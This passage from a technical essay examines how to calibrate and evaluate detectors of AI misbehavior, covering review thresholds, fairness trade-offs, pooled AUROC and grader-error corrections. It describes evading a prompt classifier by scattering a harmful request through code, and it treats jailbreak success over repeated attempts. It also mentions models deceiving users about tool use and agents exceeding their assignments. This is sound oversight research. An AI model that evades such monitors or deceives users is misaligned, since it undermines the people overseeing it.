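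The group terms ensure that the average score is right for each group in the calibration data, but they don't ensure that scores are right in every range. The regression still had a smaller worst-group error here than the step-by-step correction of groups and score ranges, which left a squared error of 0.015. This may be because one shared model with a few dozen parameters is harder to overfit.

These methods can turn an output-only detector into an input-conditioned one. The original score may come from the response alone, but the corrected score also depends on the prompt's group. As in the two-strata example, this can raise pooled AUROC without improving the ranking inside any group. (Correct probabilities in every group don't produce equal false positive rates, which matters when setting thresholds.)

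### Adding groups based on the model's reasoning

A predictor calibrated by topic can still overestimate reliability for some answers within a topic and underestimate it for others. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) also groups answers by the reasoning a model writes before answering. Another model answers questions about that reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim.

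In one example, a topic-calibrated predictor gave a set of computer-security answers an average confidence of 76%, and 75% were correct. But when the model's reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50% of its final answers were correct, compared with 91% of the rest. The published figures imply 34 answers in the first group and 53 in the second. The 95% interval for the first group's accuracy runs from about 34% to 66%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between its accuracy and the 76% average confidence, even though the authors chose the example to illustrate the problem.

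Adding these reasoning groups to the topic groups reduced the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) by 4.5% to 15% on four benchmarks of questions answered by Qwen3-8B. Topic calibration stayed about as good as before. Reasoning groups alone also did better than topics alone on three of the four benchmarks, but topics were more useful on PopQA. Adding reasoning groups also helped when Fedorova and colleagues applied the method to unsafe responses from BeaverTails.

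They prove that adding groups can reduce the error only if the new groups reveal mistakes that the existing ones miss, and that even then the error may not fall. Their method works as long as features of the reasoning remain associated with errors, even if the reasoning isn't an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. A new model or a new kind of prompt could change that association.

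### Calibrated scores that detect almost nothing

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six ways of detecting fabrication on 600 answers from four small models. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, had the lowest ECE, 0.083, but its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing. Having the model rate its own claims gave the best AUROC, 0.688, but an ECE of 0.390.

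The answers came from three sets of questions with very different rates of fabrication: 2.5% for commonsense questions, 74% for general factual questions, and 93% for TruthfulQA. Overall, 56.5% of the answers were bad. A detector that gave every answer a score of 0.565 would therefore have been perfectly calibrated but useless for detection, and semantic entropy came close to this.

Despite its low ECE, the detector almost certainly had large calibration errors within the three sets. About three quarters of the good answers were to commonsense questions, and nearly all the bad ones were to questions from the other two sets. A detector that gave commonsense answers clearly lower scores would therefore have had a high pooled AUROC. The AUROC was near 0.5, so the scores must have been similar across the sets, which means they were much too high for commonsense questions and too low for TruthfulQA.

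The semantic entropy result also depends on a correction made after the fact. The raw scores were higher for correct answers than for fabricated ones, so Cherif subtracted them from 1. In practice, an operator would need labeled examples to know that the scores needed reversing. Checking whether sampled answers agree detected fabrication on commonsense questions with an AUROC of 0.932, but only five of those 200 answers were fabricated, so this figure also calls for caution.

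### Why calibration on attacks alone is misleading

Biswas (2026) argues in *Confidently Wrong* that pooled calibration error hides dangerous mistakes. Biswas tests prompt injection detectors that score the incoming text before the model responds. The injections include instructions hidden in documents such as emails.

In the main example, a version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 scored 60 documents with hidden scams or misinformation and 778 harmless ones. Its expected calibration error was 0.062 across all the documents, which Biswas says would pass a standard audit, but 0.907 on the 60 attacks alone.

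The second number doesn't show that the detector is miscalibrated. Every document in the attacks-only group is an attack, so the error there is the average distance between the score and 1, which is zero only if every attack gets a score of 1. If a detector gave all 838 documents a score of 7.2%, the actual share of attacks, it would be perfectly calibrated but have an error of 0.93 on the attacks. In the two-strata example, the best use of the alarm and the prompt type together gives exactly the right probabilities in both strata, but still has an error of 0.42 on bad responses.

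An error measured only on attacks depends on the detector's calibration, but also on how well it separates attacks from harmless documents and on how rare attacks are. Group calibration avoids this problem because it uses groups, such as documents from email, that an operator can identify without knowing which documents are attacks.

Another of the paper's measures, "severity", has a similar flaw. It is the average of 1 minus the score over the attacks that a detector misses, and it was at least 0.99 for all three detectors wherever Biswas could estimate it. But a missed attack must score below the detector's threshold, and the thresholds were 0.004, 0.021 and 0.028, so severity could not have been lower than 0.97.

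Biswas is still right that the pooled ECE of 0.062 is not reassuring. A detector that gave every document a score of zero, and so never found anything, would have an ECE of 0.072, which is only slightly worse. Biswas also proves that when attacks are a small enough share of the data, confident misses add almost nothing to ECE.

The published counts allow a better test of the low scores. Of the 838 documents, 678 scored below the threshold of 0.004, and 13 of those (1.9%, with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 3.3%) were attacks. The detector therefore understated the risk of these low-scoring documents by a factor of at least about 4.8. This barely affects ECE because the gap is less than two percentage points.

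Even this result depends on the mix of documents in the test. If attacks made up 1.6% of the documents instead of 7.2%, and the detector behaved the same way on each kind, only about 0.4% of the documents below the threshold would be attacks, and the same low scores might be about right.

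## Setting alarm thresholds when risk varies

A calibrated probability of misbehavior lets an operator decide which responses are worth a person's time. Suppose a review costs c, and reviewing a bad response prevents harm worth h. If a response has probability p of being bad, reviewing it prevents p × h of harm on average, so the review is worthwhile when

p ≥ c / h.

If a review costs $2 and catching a bad response prevents $40 of harm, the threshold is 2/40, or 5%. Applying this rule to each response minimizes the total expected cost, because the total is the sum over responses. The same threshold works for every prompt. A 7% chance of misbehavior justifies a review whether the question was about cooking or poisons, because that probability already accounts for the prompt's effect on risk.

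*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) derives this rule for judges deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. As *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) notes, the best threshold depends on the probabilities and the costs, but not on how many cases have each score. If high-risk prompts become twice as common, the operator needs more reviewers but can keep the same threshold.

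In the two-strata example, combining the prompt type with the alarm result gives four probabilities of misbehavior: 87% for 275 responses, 14% for about 518, 8.3% for 725, and 0.2% for the rest. The table compares three thresholds, and its last three columns show the total penalty, counting each review as 1 and each missed bad response as 5, 10 or 20.

| Review if the probability is above | Reviews | Bad responses caught | Cost if h = 5 | Cost if h = 10 | Cost if h = 20 |
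|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 275 | 240 (62%) | **1,025** | 1,775 | 3,275 |
| 10% (every alarm) | 793 | 312 (80%) | 1,183 | **1,573** | 2,353 |
| 5% | 1,518 | 372 (95%) | 1,608 | 1,698 | **1,878** |

Each threshold minimizes the expected loss at the level of harm it was derived from. At a 20% threshold, the operator reviews no responses to low-risk prompts, because even an alarm raises the probability that a response is bad to only 14%. The operator therefore misses all 90 bad responses to those prompts. At 5%, the operator reviews every response to a high-risk prompt but only the flagged responses to low-risk prompts, and misses 18 bad responses, all to low-risk prompts.

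The alarm threshold should vary with the potential harm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, and approving a payment of x dollars earns 2% of x if it is legitimate and loses x if it is fraudulent. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. By the same reasoning, an operator can set a lower threshold for questions about weapons because a bad answer could do more damage, even if bad answers are no more likely.

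Many operators have a fixed number of reviewers and no agreed way to weigh harm against review time. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best policy is then still to start with the responses most likely to be bad. With 500 reviews, the operator in the example would check all 275 high-risk alarms and 225 of the low-risk ones, catching about 271 bad responses. Checking 500 alarms at random would catch about 197. By stopping at responses with a 14% chance of being bad, the operator implicitly treats catching one bad response as worth about seven reviews.

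### Equal false positive rates

An operator could instead give every good response the same chance of review, whatever the prompt. The cost rule doesn't do this. At a 5% threshold, its false positive rate is 5% for low-risk prompts and 100% for high-risk ones. The operator could bring both rates to 5% by keeping the 5% threshold for low-risk prompts and raising the high-risk threshold to 10%. This avoids 725 reviews but misses 60 more bad responses. If one miss is as bad as 20 reviews, those 60 misses are as bad as 1,200 reviews, which is more than the 725 avoided.

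Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated this tradeoff using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. A rule that detained the 30% with the highest estimated risk would have detained 32% of the black defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime and 14% of the white defendants who did not. Setting a separate threshold for each race could equalize these rates while still detaining 30% overall, but released defendants would commit an estimated 7% more violent crime.

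Equal false positive rates have a practical advantage when the probabilities are unreliable. An operator can estimate a false positive rate from good responses alone, which are plentiful, and that rate stays the same if only the base rate changes. The cost rule needs an up-to-date base rate for every stratum.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Journalists at ProPublica set off a debate about this conflict with an analysis of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The company behind the tool replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that both findings can be true, using a formula that links the error rates to the base rate π:

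FPR = π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR.

In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ like this, an imperfect tool can't have the same precision, false positive rate and true positive rate in both groups. If a misbehavior detector had 50% precision and an 80% true positive rate for both kinds of prompt in the running example, its false positive rate would have to be 0.8% for low-risk prompts and 34% for high-risk ones. The alarm in that example instead has equal error rates but unequal precision.

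Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result for probabilities in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for good cases, and equal average scores across groups for bad cases. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. If the conditions hold approximately, one of those exceptions must also hold approximately.

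Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short proof. Let a be the average score of good responses in a stratum, and let b be the average amount by which bad responses fall short of a score of 1. If the scores are calibrated, their overall average equals the base rate:

π(1 − b) + (1 − π)a = π, so b = a × (1 − π) / π.

Each stratum's calibrated detectors therefore lie on a straight line through the origin when b is plotted against a, with a slope of 99 for low-risk prompts and 2.3 for high-risk ones. The lines meet only at the origin, where the detector makes no errors. In the example, the best calibrated scores for good responses average 12% on high-risk prompts and 0.9% on low-risk ones.

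Pleiss and his co-authors show that a calibrated detector can sometimes equalize one kind of error across strata if it worsens its performance in the stratum where it does better, by reporting only the base rate for a random share of cases there. In this example, the method fails for both kinds of error, even if the detector reports the base rate for every case in the better stratum. Reporting 1% for every low-risk response would still leave the average score for good responses far below the 12% for good responses to high-risk prompts. Reporting 30% for every high-risk response would leave bad responses 0.70 short of a perfect score on average, still less than the 0.89 shortfall for bad responses to low-risk prompts.

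### Ordinary questions in a high-risk stratum

Adjusting thresholds can change who bears the false alarms, but it can't remove the conflict for people like the novelist who asks about poisons. Three other changes can reduce the harm.

Operators can divide prompts into finer risk groups. Suppose half of the high-risk prompts lead to bad responses 55% of the time and the other half only 5% of the time. If the detector can distinguish the halves, an unflagged response in the safer half has about a 1% chance of being bad. At a 5% threshold, the operator would review 5% of the 475 good responses in that half instead of all of them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that calibration alone doesn't reveal when groups are too coarse.

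Operators can also account for delays to the user. Reviewing an answer in the background doesn't delay it, but holding it until a reviewer approves it does. If delaying a good answer is as bad as doing four extra reviews, and missing a bad answer is as bad as doing 20, then holding an answer is worthwhile when 20p ≥ 1 + 4(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is bad. This raises the threshold from 5% to 21%. At the higher threshold, unflagged answers to high-risk prompts go straight to the user.

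Reviewers can spend some of their time looking for false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) describes a way to find them with a limited number of reviews. The method ranks alarms using unflagged examples that people have confirmed as safe, so that reviewers see likely false alarms first.

### Random review and a floor on suspicion

An operator using the cost rule may not notice that its probabilities are out of date. Suppose the share of bad responses to low-risk prompts rises from 1% to 5%. An alarm after such a prompt would then be right 46% of the time, well above a 20% threshold. But a detector using the old base rate would still report 14%, so nobody would review those responses and discover the change. In simulations in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), policies that made some decisions at random found the best cutoff,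 while fixed threshold rules stayed at a worse one.

The US Internal Revenue Service deals with this problem by auditing about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year, in addition to the returns it selects for suspected underpayment. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used past audits to test ways of combining the two kinds of selection. Choosing only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment gave badly biased estimates of total underpayment, but adding even a small amount of random selection greatly reduced the bias.

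They also describe a method that gives every return some chance of an audit, and riskier returns a higher chance. Weighting each audited return by the inverse of its chance of selection then gives an unbiased estimate. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use the same principle at Pinterest to estimate how often users see rule-breaking content, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*.

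If an operator reviewed a random one in 50 responses to low-risk prompts, each bad response it found would represent an estimated 50 bad responses. In the example, the operator would review 180 responses and find 1.8 bad ones on average, with a 16% chance of finding none. If the base rate rose to 5%, it would expect to find nine. A small random sample can therefore reveal a large change, but it can't measure a low rate precisely. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same difficulty. Its reviewers checked both flagged and unflagged transcripts, but violations were so rare that the estimates of how many the scanner caught had wide confidence intervals.

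Labelers' mistakes matter more when misbehavior is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a labeler that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content will produce about as many false detections as true ones.

Neither random review nor multicalibration stops an attacker who makes a dangerous request look harmless. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got past a prompt classifier by scattering pieces of a harmful request through ordinary-looking code. A simple precaution is to set a minimum base rate that the detector uses no matter how harmless the prompt looks.

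A 2% floor on the base rate would raise the reported probability of a bad response after an alarm on a low-risk prompt from 14% to 25%, above the 20% threshold for review. The operator would do 518 more reviews and catch 72 more bad responses. If each catch is worth five reviews, the floor causes a net loss equivalent to about 158 reviews on ordinary traffic. It is worthwhile only if it also prevents at least that much harm from disguised attacks. The floor should limit only how far a prompt can lower the base rate. A clean test log should still be enough to clear an agent that says its tests passed, provided neither the agent nor the user could have forged the log.

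### Cheap checks first

A second automated check costs far less than a human review, so the cost rule justifies using one at a much lower probability. In Anthropic's two-stage cascade, for example, a small classifier reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier that costs about three times as much to run. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. The first stage could tolerate many false alarms because flagged exchanges were checked again rather than refused.

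About 10% of traffic reached the second classifier, and the system cost 5.4 times less to run than the single exchange classifier. The updated second-stage model would have cut costs threefold on its own, so the two-stage design and other changes reduced them only by a further factor of about 1.8. The first stage made up 77% of the remaining cost because it ran on all traffic.

A later version replaced the first classifier with a probe on the protected model's own activations, which adds almost no computation. On real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. Fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges would therefore have ended in a refusal. This version used about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier.

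The second stage can't correct the first stage's misses, so the choice of what to escalate is important. OpenAI has used a first stage that looks for high-risk topics, such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for attempts to get around the safeguards. A topic filter is closer to sorting prompts into strata and is probably more vulnerable to an attacker who disguises the topic.

### Good rankings that fail at strict limits

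A good AUROC can mean little when the operator can tolerate only a few false alarms, as tests of prompt injection detectors show. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on prompts from other sources. The "lookalike" test uses harmless prompts that contain attack-like wording. The "standard" test has 1,993 attacks and 1,993 harmless prompts. The figures are averages over three training runs.

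| Detector | Test | AUROC | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | Lookalike | 0.923 | 23% | 54% |
| DeBERTa | Lookalike | 0.878 | 35% | 60% |
| RoBERTa | Standard | 0.840 | 10% | 31% |
| Sentence embeddings | Standard | 0.803 | 6% | 24% |

On the lookalike test, the detector with the higher AUROC caught fewer attacks at both false positive limits. LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf scanner, caught none of the test's 339 attacks at a 1% false positive rate and one at 5%. A combined detector scored an AUROC of 0.91 on prompts from the same sources as its training data, yet caught nothing at 1%. This last result is weaker evidence because the test had only 40 harmless prompts. A 1% limit therefore allowed no false positives, so one harmless prompt with a very high score was enough to bring the detection rate to zero.

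Akinrele and Gowda suspect that poor calibration largely explains the low detection rates, but they didn't test this. Ordinary recalibration can't improve these rates, because they come from the ROC curve on the test data and recalibration keeps the scores in the same order. The detectors rank some harmless prompts above most of the attacks. A separate correction for each kind of prompt could help because it can change the order, for example by lowering the scores of harmless questions about prompt injection.

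Calibration does matter when an operator chooses a threshold on one set of prompts and applies it to another, since the false positive rate may no longer be 1%. Even 1% would be too high for many services. Anthropic's production cascade flagged only 0.05% of traffic. At that rate, a detector could flag only one of the 1,993 harmless prompts in the standard test, so the test is too small to show which detectors would work under that limit.

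## What aggregate safety figures measure when risk varies

In the example with low-risk and high-risk prompts, a detector that scores only the kind of prompt has a pooled AUROC of 0.85, but an AUROC of 0.50 within each kind. The pooled figure is high because it mostly compares responses to different kinds of prompt. If one bad and one good response are picked at random, both follow the same kind of prompt only 27% of the time. In 71% of pairs, the bad response follows a high-risk prompt and the good one a low-risk prompt, so the detector ranks them correctly. In the other 2%, the reverse is true and it ranks them wrongly. If the detector also ranked responses perfectly within each kind of prompt, its pooled AUROC would rise only from 0.85 to 0.98.

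The problem gets worse as the test set includes more prompts. If there are 1,000 prompts, each with five bad and five good responses, only one in 1,000 pairs of a bad and a good response comes from the same prompt. A detector could get all the same-prompt pairs wrong and its pooled AUROC would barely change.

Pooling can also make a detector look worse than it is, as in the simulation of two medical centers by Janes and her colleagues. Suppose a detector gives good answers about cooking an average score of 0 and bad ones 1, while good answers about chemistry average 2 and bad ones 3. The scores in each of the four groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and there are equally many answers on each topic. The AUROC is 0.76 within each topic. If half the answers on each topic are bad, the pooled AUROC is 0.69. With the simulation's base rates, where 36% of cooking answers and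 83% of chemistry answers are bad, it is 0.85.

### The covariate-adjusted ROC curve

Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, proposed a measure that leaves out comparisons between different kinds of case. They used it to measure how well a blood test detects prostate cancer among men of the same age. For a detector, the calculation has two steps:

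1. For each bad response, find the share of good responses to the same kind of prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. This is the bad response's percentile.
2. For each false positive rate f, find the share of bad responses with a percentile of at least 1 − f. Plotting these shares against f gives the curve.

The adjusted area under the curve is the average percentile of bad answers among good answers on the same topic. Suppose good answers about chemistry score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and a bad one scores 0.7. Good answers about cooking score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a bad one scores 0.25. Each bad answer scores above three of the four good answers on its own topic, so the adjusted area is 0.75. The pooled AUROC is 0.69 because the bad cooking answer scores below most of the good chemistry answers.

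If the detector has the same ROC curve in every stratum, the adjusted curve is that curve. Otherwise it is an average of the strata's curves, weighted by each stratum's share of the bad responses. In the two-strata example, high-risk prompts make up 10% of traffic but have 77% of the weight. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 on high-risk prompts and 0.5 on low-risk ones would have an adjusted area of 0.81 despite doing no better than chance on 90% of traffic, so separate figures for each stratum are still necessary.

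Treating each prompt as its own stratum gives a within-prompt AUROC, as in the paired tests of lie detectors. This requires several responses per prompt, which records of real traffic rarely contain. Janes and colleagues instead estimate how a covariate shifts the scores of healthy patients, then compute percentiles from that model. After they adjusted for age and sex, two hearing tests for infants had AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.60. With the false positive rate held at 20%, the tests detected 35% and 33% of impaired ears. They consider these detection rates more useful than the AUROCs, which measure how well a test identifies the sick patient in a pair, a choice clinics never have to make.

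The adjusted curve leaves out the predictive value of the prompt. The detector that scores only the stratum has an adjusted area of 0.50, yet an operator who used it to choose which 10% of responses to review would find 77% of the bad ones. Adding the prompt type to the alarm improves the pooled AUROC but not the adjusted area. The pooled figure is the relevant one for deciding which responses to review, as long as the mix of prompts stays the same, but the adjusted figure is better evidence that a detector can recognize misbehavior.

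### Two kinds of wrong answer

An aggregate AUROC also depends on which kinds of bad response are in the test set. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues (2026) asked four language models each of several hundred factual questions three times. They counted a question as a hallucination if none of the three answers was right. They called the hallucination "flickering" if all three answers differed and a "ghost" if at least two matched. In one ghost, a model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport a football player plays.

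The detector measures how much the three answers disagree. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, it separated flickering errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96. For ghosts, which are repeated errors, the AUROCs were 0.34 to 0.55, so the detector was often no better than chance and sometimes ranked these errors as safer than correct answers.

Both kinds of error are compared with the same correct answers, so the aggregate is a weighted average:

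aggregate AUROC = ghost share × ghost AUROC + (1 − ghost share) × flickering AUROC.

The ghost share ranged from 16% to 77%, and this variation is large enough to reverse a comparison. The table shows results for two models on PopQA, a set of trivia questions. The aggregates follow from the formula.

| | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosts, as a share of errors | 65% | 16% |
| AUROC on ghosts | 0.52 | 0.44 |
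| AUROC on flickering errors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Aggregate AUROC | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The detector did worse on both kinds of error for Dream than for LLaDA, but its aggregate score was higher for Dream because Dream rarely repeated a wrong answer. The figure for Dream's ghosts comes from only about 20 questions. The mix of errors depends on the model as well as the questions. Of the 347 questions that both models got wrong, 181 were ghosts for LLaDA and flickering for Dream, while only 17 were the reverse.

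Much of the gap in detectability is circular, because agreement between answers both defines the two groups and produces the detector's score. Darshan and colleagues therefore kept the groups but switched to detectors that compare the wording or meaning of the full responses. The gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations. These detectors still used the three responses that had defined the groups. In a smaller test that used separate responses for grouping and detection, the gap was clear on two datasets but close to zero on PopQA when the detector compared meanings.

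The ghost share is less certain than the gap, because LLaDA's share on PopQA fell from 65% to 20% under a stricter test of whether two answers mean the same thing. Ghosts are partly detectable. A classifier that used signals from how LLaDA and Dream generate a single answer reached AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.79 on them.

### When the mix of prompts changes

The rate of misbehavior in real use depends on the mix of prompts in the same way. If high-risk prompts grow from 10% to 20% of traffic in the two-strata example, the share of bad responses rises from 3.9% to 6.8% with no change in the model:

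0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, and 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%.

A change in the mix of prompts can also hide a decline in safety. Suppose a new model is worse on both kinds of prompt, with bad responses to 1.2% of low-risk prompts and 33% of high-risk ones. If high-risk prompts also fall to 5% of traffic, the overall rate drops from 3.9% to 2.8%. Applying the new model's rates to the old mix removes this effect and gives 4.4%.

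OpenAI does something similar with real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with one model, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had a newer model write the next response. An automated grader checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

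To separate the effect of the prompts from other sources of error, the team had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own period of use and to older ones from GPT-5.2's period, keeping everything else the same. The difference in prompts changed each category's measured rate by at most a factor of about 2.5. That limit is small compared with the largest forecasting error but larger than the 1.7-fold rise in the two-strata example.

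The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live system, not to the prompts. Overall, the forecasts did not beat the assumption that each rate would stay unchanged from the previous model. They did better for behaviors whose rates changed by at least half, correctly predicting the direction 84% of the time.

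Rates also varied while a single model was in use. For the median category, they varied more within a release than between consecutive releases, though the categories with the largest changes varied more between releases. A company that compares the last month of an old model with the first month of a new one could therefore mistake ordinary variation for the effect of the new model. OpenAI also changed its system prompts while these models were in use, so the mix of user prompts may explain only part of the variation.

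These rates come from a sample of OpenAI's traffic that excludes business customers, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled.

Outside researchers usually have to use older public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested OpenAI models on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024. On average, the resulting rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones. Errors were far larger for six agent-related categories, probably because WildChat contains few conversations of that kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

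Some published rates come from prompts a company chose for their difficulty. In its system card for the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI warns that error rates on its Production Benchmarks do not represent average traffic, because it built the benchmarks around cases that earlier models handled badly. Such a test can show whether a new model does better on those cases, but not how often users will get a bad response.

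### Correcting for the detector's errors

Most reported rates count a detector's flags, including false ones, and miss whatever the detector overlooks. If a share π of responses is bad, the share that the detector flags is

flagged = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language models that grade other models:

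π = (flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The correction is exact if the two error rates are right. But a pooled false positive rate can change with the mix of prompts, even if the detector stays the same. Suppose a detector catches 80% of bad responses to both low-risk and high-risk prompts, but flags 2% of good responses to low-risk prompts and 15% of good responses to high-risk ones. In the old month 10% of prompts are high-risk, and in the new month 20% are.

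| | Low-risk prompts | High-risk prompts | Old month | New month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 1% | 30% | 3.9% | 6.8% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 15% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Flagged | 2.8% | 34.5% | 6.0% | 9.1% |
| Corrected with the old pooled rate | | | 3.9% | **8.0%** |
| Corrected by stratum | 1% | 30% | 3.9% | **6.8%** |

An operator who measured the false positive rate only in the old month would report that misbehavior had more than doubled. About 1.2 points of the increase would come from the outdated false positive rate, and the rest from the change in prompts. Correcting each stratum separately and then weighting by the new mix of prompts removes the error from the outdated rate and shows that neither stratum's misbehavior rate has changed.

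Correcting each stratum separately requires accurate error rates for each one, and these are hard to get when misbehavior is rare. If the operator estimated the false positive rate for low-risk prompts at 3% instead of 2%, the corrected misbehavior rate there would be slightly below zero. Labeling 1,000 good responses would give a 2% false positive rate only to within about 0.9 points, so the estimate of 1% misbehavior could easily be off by a full percentage point. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a related problem with weak detectors. The correction divides by the difference between the true and false positive rates, so it magnifies errors when the two are close. With rates of 30% and 25%, a one-point error in the share of flagged responses changes the estimate by 20 points.

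No correction can recover misbehavior that a detector never flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle customers' transactions. The automated check flagged nothing, so the corrected rate could not be above zero, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

Researchers often measure a grader's error rates on one kind of material and apply them to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. The study measured the model's error rates on 164 pairs and used those rates to correct results for 65,704. None of the 164 pairs had two human-written comments, so the paper calls the assumption that the error rates carry over plausible but untested. Dobi and colleagues note that the correction also goes wrong if a sample includes more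 high-risk content and that content is harder to label.

A grader's error rates can also differ between models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which attacks on two systems actually succeed 50% of the time and the grader is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The measured rates differ because the grader has true and false positive rates of 76% and 16% on the first system but 90% and 30% on the second. Such differences also occur in practice, as earlier researchers found that graders often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one.

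The same caution applies to comparisons that companies publish. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that the model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. The actual drop in misbehavior could be larger or smaller. If flags fell from 0.20% to 0.10% of tasks and the false positive rate was 0.08% for both models, real misbehavior would have fallen by a factor of six. If the monitor was worse at recognizing Astra's misbehavior than Sol's, misbehavior could have fallen by less than half.

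*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, handles this uncertainty by reporting several figures. It gives the rate of violations that a program can verify as a lower bound, then adds those that a language model flags. It reports the corrected rate separately to show how much the grader's errors matter.

### One attempt or many

An average rate also doesn't determine how often a model will fail if users can try again. Suppose users send each prompt in the two-strata example ten times, and every attempt is independent. About 10% of low-risk prompts and 97% of high-risk ones will produce at least one bad response, which is about 18% of prompts overall. Applying the average rate of 3.9% to every prompt would give a prediction of 33%.

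Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect when they sent each of 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models, 49 times for each of 49 combinations of sampling settings. Higher temperatures make a model's choice of words more random. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts that had almost never worked began to work occasionally, while others worked less often.

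Published comparisons of attacks sometimes mix the success rate for a single attempt with the rate of succeeding at least once in many attempts. In one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of prompts with 392 attempts at each, while an older method succeeded on 31% with one attempt at each. Even a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts.

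They also sent 160 prompts from another study to Llama 2 7B without any disguise, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts, close to the 88% the other study reported for its best attack. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is rough. Some of the prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and counting answers to those as successful attacks makes a model look less safe than it is.

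*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of attempts can change which attack appears stronger. Against the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that hides it in a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points, but the rewriting attack could use up to 25 responses while the story attack used one. When both could use up to five, the story attack won by 50 points. The second test also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

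In another test, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 undisguised harmful requests 100 times. A language-model grader counted 50% of the requests as successful, compared with none in the single-attempt test. A cruder grader, which counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, counted 100%. Repeated attempts magnify a grader's mistakes as well as the model's. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and any flag counts as a success, 63% of requests will appear to succeed within 100 attempts even if the model never misbehaves.

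### Rare failures at large scale

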